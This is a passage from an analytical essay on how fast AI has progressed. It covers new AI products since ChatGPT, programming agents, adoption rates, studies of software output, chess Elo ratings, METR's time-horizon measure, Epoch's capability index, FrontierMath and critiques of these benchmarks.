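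Rodriguez argues in his July 2026 reply to Sutskever that the field is probably in an age of research and an age of engineering at once, because much of today's research is industrial-scale engineering. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, gives an example in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If so, several flagship releases in that period drew on one large idea.

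Morris's four breakthroughs don't settle whether research slowed down in Sutskever's age of scaling, because the count depends on the date of learning from human feedback. By Morris's dates, two breakthroughs came in the age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and two in the five years after that, so large ideas arrived faster in the period supposedly devoted only to scaling. If learning from human feedback dates from 2017, three came in the age of research and one in the age of scaling.

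## How often new uses have arrived since 2022

ChatGPT opened up a new use but contained hardly any new ideas. OpenAI (2022) built it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, using the same method of learning from human feedback as InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions. The main change was the addition of sample conversations written by human trainers, who played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" and did not expect much. Willison (2023) quotes an account of employees betting on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users after five days.

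The table lists six new uses, starting with ChatGPT. Each date is the month the developer first released the product to outsiders, even if only to subscribers or testers. Several of the products are agents, which are programs built around a language model that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files and running commands, and check the results as they go.

| First release | New use | Product | Nearest earlier use | Months since previous entry |
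|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Open-ended conversation and writing | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Chatbots with scripted replies | – |
| Mar 2023 | Answers that draw on web searches and on code the assistant runs | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | Chat from the model's memory | 4 |
| Dec 2024 | Long research reports with sources | Deep Research (Google) | Chat with web search | 21 |
| Feb 2025 | Changes throughout a software project, which the agent tests itself | Claude Code (Anthropic), Copilot agent mode (GitHub) | Code suggestions | 2 |
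| Aug 2025 | Proofs of competition-level mathematical problems | Deep Think (Google) | Textbook proofs in chat | 6 |
| Feb 2026 | Projects that a lead agent divides among a group of agents | Agent teams in Claude Code (Anthropic) | Single coding agents | 6 |

The five gaps add up to 39 months, so the mean is just under eight months. The outside uses of 1964 to 1980 came 3.2 years apart on average, about five times as long. Both lists are short, but if uses had arrived at random and at the same average rate in both periods, a ratio that large would occur only about 1% of the time. This count supports the common view that new uses now arrive every six to twelve months. The recent uses also reached far more people than early systems like PUFF, which served a single hospital.

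Some of the dates are open to dispute. The first plugins went to testers from a waiting list, and paying users in general could not have ChatGPT run code until July 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *2025 Year in Review*, dates Google's Deep Research to February 2025, but Google released it in December 2024 and OpenAI released its own version in February. *Agentic Much?* (2026) dates the first coding assistant with agent-like abilities to 2024, and adds that virtually all the major AI companies had released one by spring 2025. Moving these dates would change individual gaps but not the mean. The last entry's date does affect the mean, which would fall to 6.6 months if that entry were moved to July 2025, when Claude Code could already start subordinate agents.

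It is harder to settle whether all six are new kinds of task. Two are better versions of older uses. An assistant with web search can produce a long research report if it works for many minutes instead of a few seconds, and a group of agents does the same work as one agent, but more of it. Without these two, the mean gap is 11 months. Mathematical proofs are a borderline case, because ChatGPT could write out textbook proofs in 2022, although it often got them wrong. If proofs also count as an improvement on an older use, three uses remain and the mean gap is 13.5 months, slightly longer than in the common view. A broader list would shorten the gaps again, since this one leaves out products that generate images, video or speech.

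The gaps are also very uneven. The table has no entries between March 2023 and December 2024, then four within fourteen months. The last three depend heavily on reasoning models, which nearly every major laboratory had adopted by the end of 2025 (Willison, 2025). One large idea can therefore lead to several new uses in quick succession, even while new ideas of that size remain rare.

### Programming, from completion to delegation

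GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls this first generation of tools autocomplete. The programmer still decided what each part of the program should do and in what order to write it.

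ChatGPT added conversation five months later. A programmer could describe a fault, paste in the code and copy the answer back. OpenAI's release post includes a conversation about a program whose error messages never appear. ChatGPT's first reply is a request for more of the code, and its next suggests that the program may never close one of its internal communication channels. From September 2023, Copilot and its rival Cursor offered chat inside the code editor, so programmers no longer had to copy code back and forth.

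In early 2025, programmers began to hand whole tasks to AI agents. A programmer describes a change, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The programmer approves the edits and remains responsible for the result. Demirer and colleagues call these agents synchronous because a person supervises them while they work.

In May 2025 GitHub released an asynchronous agent, which works alone. The programmer assigns it an open task from the project's list, and it does the work on a cloud computer and submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes for people to review. By this stage the programmer mostly describes tasks and judges results. The two kinds of agent have since become less distinct, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

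Lawson (2026), a programmer, writes in *AI tribalism* that at the beginning of 2025 he considered language models amusing toys, unsuitable for real software. A year later, Claude Code was writing about 90% of his code. He writes a specification, refines it with the agent and lets the agent do the rest. A second AI tool then looks for bugs, and he passes its findings back to the agent. He could not tell whether to credit a new model, reinforcement learning or the clever design of Claude Code for the change.

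Several programmers date the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Willison (2026) describes it as a moment when slightly better models crossed an "invisible capability line" and much harder coding problems became possible. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) describes a programmer who, after almost four decades, wrote the last lines of code by hand in late 2025. No new kind of coding product came out that November. By the table's standard, Opus 4.5 was just a better version of an existing product, but it changed more for these programmers than the first release of coding agents had.

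Demirer and colleagues found the same turning point in the output of programmers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their extra output fell from its initial peak, levelled off during the summer and autumn, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 was available. Practice with the tool is unlikely to explain the rise, because Copilot's early users in 2022 showed no similar rise while its underlying model stayed the same. But the data end in December 2025, so the evidence for the rise covers only about a month.

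### A user's account of the change

Delegation has spread beyond programming. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, published one book about working with AI in early 2024 and another in October 2026. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing (2026), he compares how he would have made a set of charts at each date. In early 2024, he would have guided a chatbot through every step. In 2026, he gave a couple of sentences of suggestions to a lead agent, which started other agents as needed, instructed them and passed information back to him. The research, graphs, layout and citations took minutes instead of hours, and the AI also caught a mistake in his arithmetic. Because extra versions took him no effort, he asked for many, picked some and sent others back with comments as vague as "make it better".

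Mollick's first book described two ways of working with AI. "Centaurs" divide tasks between themselves and the AI, while "cyborgs" blend their work with the AI's. His second book adds "conjurers", who assign work to agents and evaluate the results. He considers this the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that people lose control over exactly how the agents reach those results.

He is an enthusiast with a book to sell, and making charts for a newsletter is an easy test because he could discard the versions he disliked. His account shows what a skilled user could do in October 2026, which may be far from what most users did. A few months earlier, in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, he wrote that the older method of prompting and checking one step at a time was still common and useful.

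### From release to routine use

How often companies release new uses is a poor guide to how quickly people adopt them. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, doubling about every nine and a half months. Firms adopted AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau's survey, using the same question each time, found that about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double. McKinsey, a consulting firm that surveys mostly larger companies, found in August 2026 that the share reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was flat, at 37%.

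Programmers have been among the quickest to use AI routinely. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by 170,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) in Python code from the United States. Demirer and colleagues found that contributions carrying Claude Code's signature grew from nothing to more than 5% of all public contributions on GitHub in about a year. The true share must be higher, since many programmers submit the agent's work under their own names.

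Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy about as slowly as electricity or the internet did, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). They distinguish invention, application and adoption, each with its own speed limits. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives an example from legal research. Training a new language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is application, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is adoption.

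Narayanan and Kapoor also split adoption into two stages. Individuals first learn to use a product, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt to it. Narayanan applied this to programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk about the essay. The language model is the invention and the AI code editor is the application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and after full adaptation software might become extremely personal. A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage, invention, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly.

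People who expect faster change reply that AI needs no new equipment. A household that wanted the internet in the 1990s had to buy a computer, pay for a slow telephone connection and wait for useful websites to appear, while a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day it is released. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months as a clear example of fast adoption. Instagram and Netflix took years longer to reach that number.

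In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this reply, conceding that instant access has probably made adoption "slightly faster". They think it feels dramatically faster because people have to decide whether to adopt each new use as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide against it. They reject the comparison with other services because Instagram becomes useful only once a person's friends have joined, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT's growth in its first two months mostly reflected curiosity, and that a year later it had grown only from 100 million users to 200 million.

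ChatGPT's growth since then weakens this last objection, because curiosity alone can't explain 1.2 billion weekly users. But the paper's main question is how much people use a new capability, and for what. When OpenAI offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, users had to select them from a menu. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users did so on any given day. Even among paying users, the share was below 7%, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

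Reasoning models also show how quickly some barriers can fall. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose automatically when to use reasoning, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use rose dramatically. The new default meant that users no longer had to choose a reasoning model from a menu. Doctors face obstacles that software updates cannot remove, such as malpractice liability and medical device regulation. How fast AI spreads through the economy probably depends on how many of the remaining barriers a software update can remove.

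### Whether faster coding yields more software

Demirer and colleagues tested whether heavy use of AI leads to more finished products. They combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's internal data on who used which Copilot features. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers from the same year may have used AI without leaving any public trace. They then compared how much each developer's weekly output changed from its earlier average. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a finished version for users.

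| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

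The study's headline figure is a 180% increase in coding activity, measured in commits. Releases rose by only 30%. The study gives no release figure for asynchronous agents because they cannot publish software themselves.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look better than it is. To check, the team ran the same analysis on Docker, a widely used programming tool without AI. Docker adopters produced 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of synchronous agents, so busy periods could explain only a small part of the gain.

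The percentages are averages over developers, and the least active developers gained the most. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Total output therefore probably grew by less than these averages.

The gain in releases is also less certain than the gain in commits. It came mainly from users of Claude Code, whose releases rose by 29%. The estimates for GitHub's synchronous agent and Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may attract more skilled programmers because it runs from a text command line. Smaller experiments disagree on whether coding agents raise or lower productivity. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35–40%.

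The researchers explain the shrinking gains by the human work that each stage still requires. Somebody has to review the code, fit it into the project and decide when it is ready. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next stage grows by

(0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3),

provided that people put in the same effort as before. They chose the numbers to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their earlier level, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, compared with 1.51 in the data. Repeating the calculation through the remaining stages gives 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%.

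According to the formula, even if code were unlimited, so that *A* were infinite, the number of files would rise by only 59% and releases by about 9%. Autocomplete had therefore already produced nearly all the gains possible from faster code-writing alone. Synchronous agents raised releases by a further 20%, more than this limit, which suggests that they also help with later stages, such as summarising changes for reviewers. The model is very simple, and the team regards the numbers as suggestive. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blamed ways of working that date from before AI, an example of the slow adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and suggested that companies move people to the later stages.

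App stores show the same pattern on a larger scale. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for Google's Chrome browser also multiplied. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the new apps were poor or users were not finding them among so many others.

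They also had no data on software that companies write for internal use or programs that people make only for themselves. The blogger thezvi, who does not code, now has AI write a small program whenever something about a website annoys him. Such a program may be useful every day to its one user, but it will never appear in an app store.

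## Measured performance, from chess ratings to task length

Counts of ideas and uses depend on how large an event must be to be included. Test scores avoid that choice because they measure how well a system performs a task. But few tests cover AI's early decades. Most current benchmarks date from after 2010, and no program of the 1960s could have attempted them. Chess is the main exception, because programs have played rated games against people since 1967.

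### Chess programs since 1967

Chess players measure their strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed around 1960. It predicts a player's score in a game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players expect 0.5 each, a lead of 200 points is worth 0.76, and a lead of 400 is worth 0.91. After each game, the rating changes by a fixed number, often 20, multiplied by the actual score minus the expected one. A player rated 1,500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1,700, so a win adds 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points.

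The chess rating scale is logarithmic. The ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's doubles with every 120 points of difference between them, reaching 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800. So if a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The ratings below are approximate, and the last comes from lists on which programs play only each other.

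| Year | Program | Rating | Points a year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI, the first program to play in human tournaments | 1,500 | – |
| 1983 | Belle, the first to reach the rank of master | 2,250 | 47 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, the first to beat a grandmaster in a tournament | 2,550 | 60 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov | 2,850 | 33 |
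| 2026 | Stockfish, a free program | 3,600 | 26 |

Deep Blue played too few public games to earn a rating. It scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800, and by Elo's formula that result corresponds to a rating of about 2,850.

In the thirty years from Mac Hack to Deep Blue, the best program gained about 45 points a year, so its odds against a fixed opponent doubled every 2.7 years. The gains since 1997 look slower partly because Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer with specially made chips. The best programs for home computers played at perhaps 2,400 that year, and the gain from that level has been about 41 points a year. Chess programs have therefore improved at a fairly steady pace for almost sixty years, and were no slower to improve in the early years.

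Faster hardware explains much of this gain. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, so speed doubled about ten times while the rating rose 600 points. Even if faster search accounted for the whole gain, each doubling of speed added only about 60 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.4.

### An index of 8,858 tests

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) looked for a similar relationship across the whole field. They collected counts of AI papers and patents, ratings of chess programs, scores on ImageNet and the Penn Treebank, and their own index combining 8,858 benchmark tasks. Each pairs a task with a dataset, such as translating a particular collection of English sentences into German.

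Douglas and Verstyuk's index rises whenever a system beats the best earlier result on a task. Raising the best accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, is an improvement of 5%. Suppose two tasks improve on the same day, one by 5% and the other by 10%, and researchers have so far submitted 30 results for the first and 10 for the second. Tasks with more results count for more, so the average improvement is (30 × 5 + 10 × 10)/40, or 6.25%. They multiply this by the number of improved tasks and divide by the number of tasks added over the past year. With 2 improved tasks and 200 new ones, the index rises by 0.0625% that day. The daily rises compound, as in a stock market index.

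The result depends on how each task is scored, because some tasks report an error rate, and improvement is then measured as the percentage fall in errors. An increase in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, while the same change recorded as a fall in errors from 10% to 5% counts as 50%. Most of the tasks also attracted little competition, since only 1,106 have ten or more results.

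Papers and patents double about every ten years. The benchmark measures, including chess, double every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents have grown at about that rate since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk find that the "AI winters", slumps in funding and confidence usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, do not stand out in their data. This is weak evidence of steady progress, because their data before 2000 have only one point per decade and a six-year slump could fall between two points. The first improvements in the benchmark index also date only from 2004.

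### Five doublings of computing power for one of output

Douglas and Verstyuk explain the ten-year doubling with a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8.

*Y* is research output, *K* is the total speed of the computers in use in the United States, *L* is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and *A* is research productivity, or how much a given combination of people and machines produces. If *K* doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade and grows 32-fold. Output then grows by a factor of 32^0.2, or 2. If the number of researchers also doubled in that decade, output would grow by another factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, for a total increase of about 3.5-fold.

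Douglas and Verstyuk took their exponents, including the 0.2, from payrolls rather than fitting them to their data. In a competitive market, a factor's share of income should match its exponent, and wages make up about 80% of the value that American research and development firms add. They fitted only the average level of *A* for each series, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

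The formula accounts for between 66% and 93% of the variation in the six series. This is weaker support for the formula than it may seem, because two quantities that both grow for decades will match fairly well whether or not one causes the other. The slope also fits papers and patents better than benchmarks, which double three or four times as fast as the formula predicts from computing alone.

Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that the problem is *K*, because they assumed that AI always used the same share of the country's computers, and that share has almost certainly risen. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months over those years. If *K* had grown that fast, *K*^0.2 would have doubled every 30 months, which is close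 to the measured 2.5 to 3 years for benchmarks. On this account, performance improves faster than it used to because computing power, its largest input, grows faster, even though each doubling still adds as little as before.

### The length of tasks

Most benchmarks last only a few years, because new models soon get nearly everything right and researchers need a harder test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a set of short lines that don't form a long trend, since a score on one test does not translate into a score on the next. METR's time horizon connects them by measuring the difficulty of every task by how long it takes a person.

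*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) combines three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks are 66 small steps in a programmer's work, each taking between one and thirty seconds. HCAST covers longer software tasks, and RE-Bench has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The team timed people with relevant experience on these tasks and recorded how often each AI model succeeded at them.

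METR then fits a curve for each model, on which the odds of success fall by the same factor every time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the length at which success and failure are equally likely. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at the shorter length to even at the longer one, which is 3.4 doublings away, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. The curve has the same shape as Elo's formula, with each task treated as an opponent whose rating rises with its length.

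GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. The first three rows below come from the table that METR (2026) published in January. The last row gives the rate that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported later that year. The growth rates are calculated from these figures.

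| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8-fold |

The 2019–2025 average includes the fast recent years, which shorten it, so the contrast between the years before and after 2024 is larger than the table shows. Even the slower estimate of four months is 1.7 times as fast as that average, so progress on this measure has accelerated in the strict sense. But the series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so it contains no evidence about the early decades.

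### When the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. According to a METR (2026) progress report, the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate was very noisy. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

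Such wide intervals make it impossible to say how much better one model is than the last, but they affect the long-run trend less. Measured task length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the doubling time was 5.6 months, and if it was 66 hours, the doubling time was 3.5 months. A thirteenfold uncertainty about the model leaves the doubling time uncertain by a factor of only 1.6. Over six months, the same uncertainty would make the doubling time useless, so claims about acceleration within 2026 need better tests.

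METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as ones that would take people far longer than the original tasks, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still followed an exponential trend, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful.

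### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI solves the problem of short-lived benchmarks in another way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. It predicts a model's result on a benchmark as

1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *b*))),

where *c* is the model's capability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an *s* of 0.1, a model at 140 should get half the answers right, a model at 150 should get 73%, and one at 160 should get 88%. Epoch AI finds the values that fit all the published results best. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took tests in common with both.

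The index's units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, so a doubling time would be meaningless, but a change in slope is meaningful. The best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Over the two years to September 2026, it grew 14 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once, around when the first reasoning models came out, and has been steady since. When METR's result for Mythos caused alarm in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was close to the trend on the ECI, which covers far more than software.

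The trend may look different when unreleased models are included. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on the benchmark index the company uses. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of improvement, but he thinks the internal models rule that reading out.

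Outsiders cannot check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. The result doesn't contradict the steady public trend, since it concerns one company and includes models not yet released.

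Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top-scoring model on the ECI changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, the best score rises by only about 2 points in that time, which is about a twelfth of the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. How often the leader changes depends on competition as much as on progress. If one company improves its model by 15 points once a year, the leader changes once a year, but if four equally good companies do the same and release three months apart, it changes four times a year even though the technology advances no faster.

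### FrontierMath's fourth tier

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A computer can check the answers, and the problems take experts hours or days to solve. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% in the first ten months of 2025. Scores rose much faster on Tier 4, a harder set of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier exhausted.

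The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version of June 2026 has 43, after a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. When the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, so the first score may have been too low. But such errors can't explain much of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would mean the model solved under 9% of the others.

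Comparing this rise with the progress of chess programs is meaningless without knowing how the problems vary in difficulty. The odds of solving a problem rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, a factor of roughly 770, which is about 1,150 points on Elo's scale. Chess programs took some 25 years to gain that many. But if all 43 problems were equally hard, a model slightly below that level would solve none and a slightly better one would solve all of them, so the score could go from 0 to 100% with a single release. If the problems ranged from school exercises to famous conjectures, the same improvement might add only a few points. The score shows that AI became able to solve problems of a certain difficulty between July 2025 and September 2026. It is weak evidence of how far ability rose in that period, and no evidence of how far it could rise afterwards.

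Benchmarks that include human results offer a firmer comparison with the early decades. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that, in cases where AI overtook human experts, it had repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, the best models had passed the experts. Chess programs took sixteen years to go from ordinary tournament player to master.

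Part of that large difference comes from selection. A study of cases in which AI overtook experts leaves out the tasks on which it hasn't, and those may take decades. Margondai and colleagues themselves cite a 12% success rate for robots at real household tasks. Researchers also targeted chess from the start, whereas they wrote GPQA when language models could already answer more than a third of its questions correctly.

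### Disputes over the time horizon

METR's measure attracts more criticism than any other, partly because so many forecasts depend on it. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the economy, because the tasks are artificial. A computer scores them all, none involves dealing with other people or agents, few involve scarce resources, and very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had earlier raised a more basic objection. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the quality of the problems but rejected human working time as a measure of their difficulty. A task may take a person a day because it is hard or because it involves a lot of easy work, and the second kind may be trivial for a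 computer.

METR itself had published most of the points about realism. Its defenders can also reply that these points affect the length of the horizons more than their pace of growth. If real work is five times as hard as METR's tasks, every model's horizon should be a fifth as long, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this reply by reworking the human times. METR had treated them as exact, although some came from a few attempts and others were estimates for tasks that no person had completed. Errors in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. He could not test for one bias that might affect the doubling time. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, in which case METR has underestimated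 how long those tasks would take an ordinary expert.

Another criticism concerns the 50% success bar. In his May 2026 essay, Marcus argued that it ignores reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems, and that raising the bar to 80% or 95% would make the same tasks hard again. METR measured Opus 4.5 at almost five hours at the 50% bar, but the model's fitted curve implies a 90% success rate only on tasks of about seven minutes.

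As with realism, requiring a higher success rate doesn't necessarily change the pace of improvement. Witkin accepts that models improve at a similar rate when the threshold is 80% instead of 50%. But the two horizons don't always rise together. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was no better than those of older models.

The test itself has also changed. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new set, the estimate for the same model, Opus 4.5, rose from 289 minutes to 320. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The 11% increase is about a seventh of a doubling. That is negligible in a trend over several years, but at the recent rate it would equal about two and a half weeks of apparent progress.

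METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI model would achieve the same improvement. METR tested models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. Of the newer models, GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so the models had only recently become useful on an open-ended problem that people had already worked on for two years.

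### Benchmarks and real research work

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the reply that realism affects only the level of time horizons, not their growth. He compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. METR had not measured the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from their ECI scores. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model of September 2026, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. He also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

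OpenAI's results are more mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed real research tasks without help, with the tasks grouped by how many hours a person would need. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI. The last two come from placing the groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through those points.

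| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon for real work grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, close to the four months on METR's tasks, though it remained far shorter than the 16 hours or more that the best models reached on those tasks. At 80% success it hardly grew, as Naam found. Agents became much more likely to finish long assignments but scarcely more reliable on short ones. A curve through two points gives only rough estimates, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and the forecasters he criticises disagree largely because they use different success rates.

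Naam's critics have answered that the ECI may be the wrong basis for his estimates, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies he examined, and that some real tasks are impossible. The last point matters a lot when the required success rate is 80%. If a fifth of the assignments were impossible as given, even a perfect agent would succeed at most 80% of the time, and its horizon would be close to zero. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks of the kind that employees discover only by trying them.

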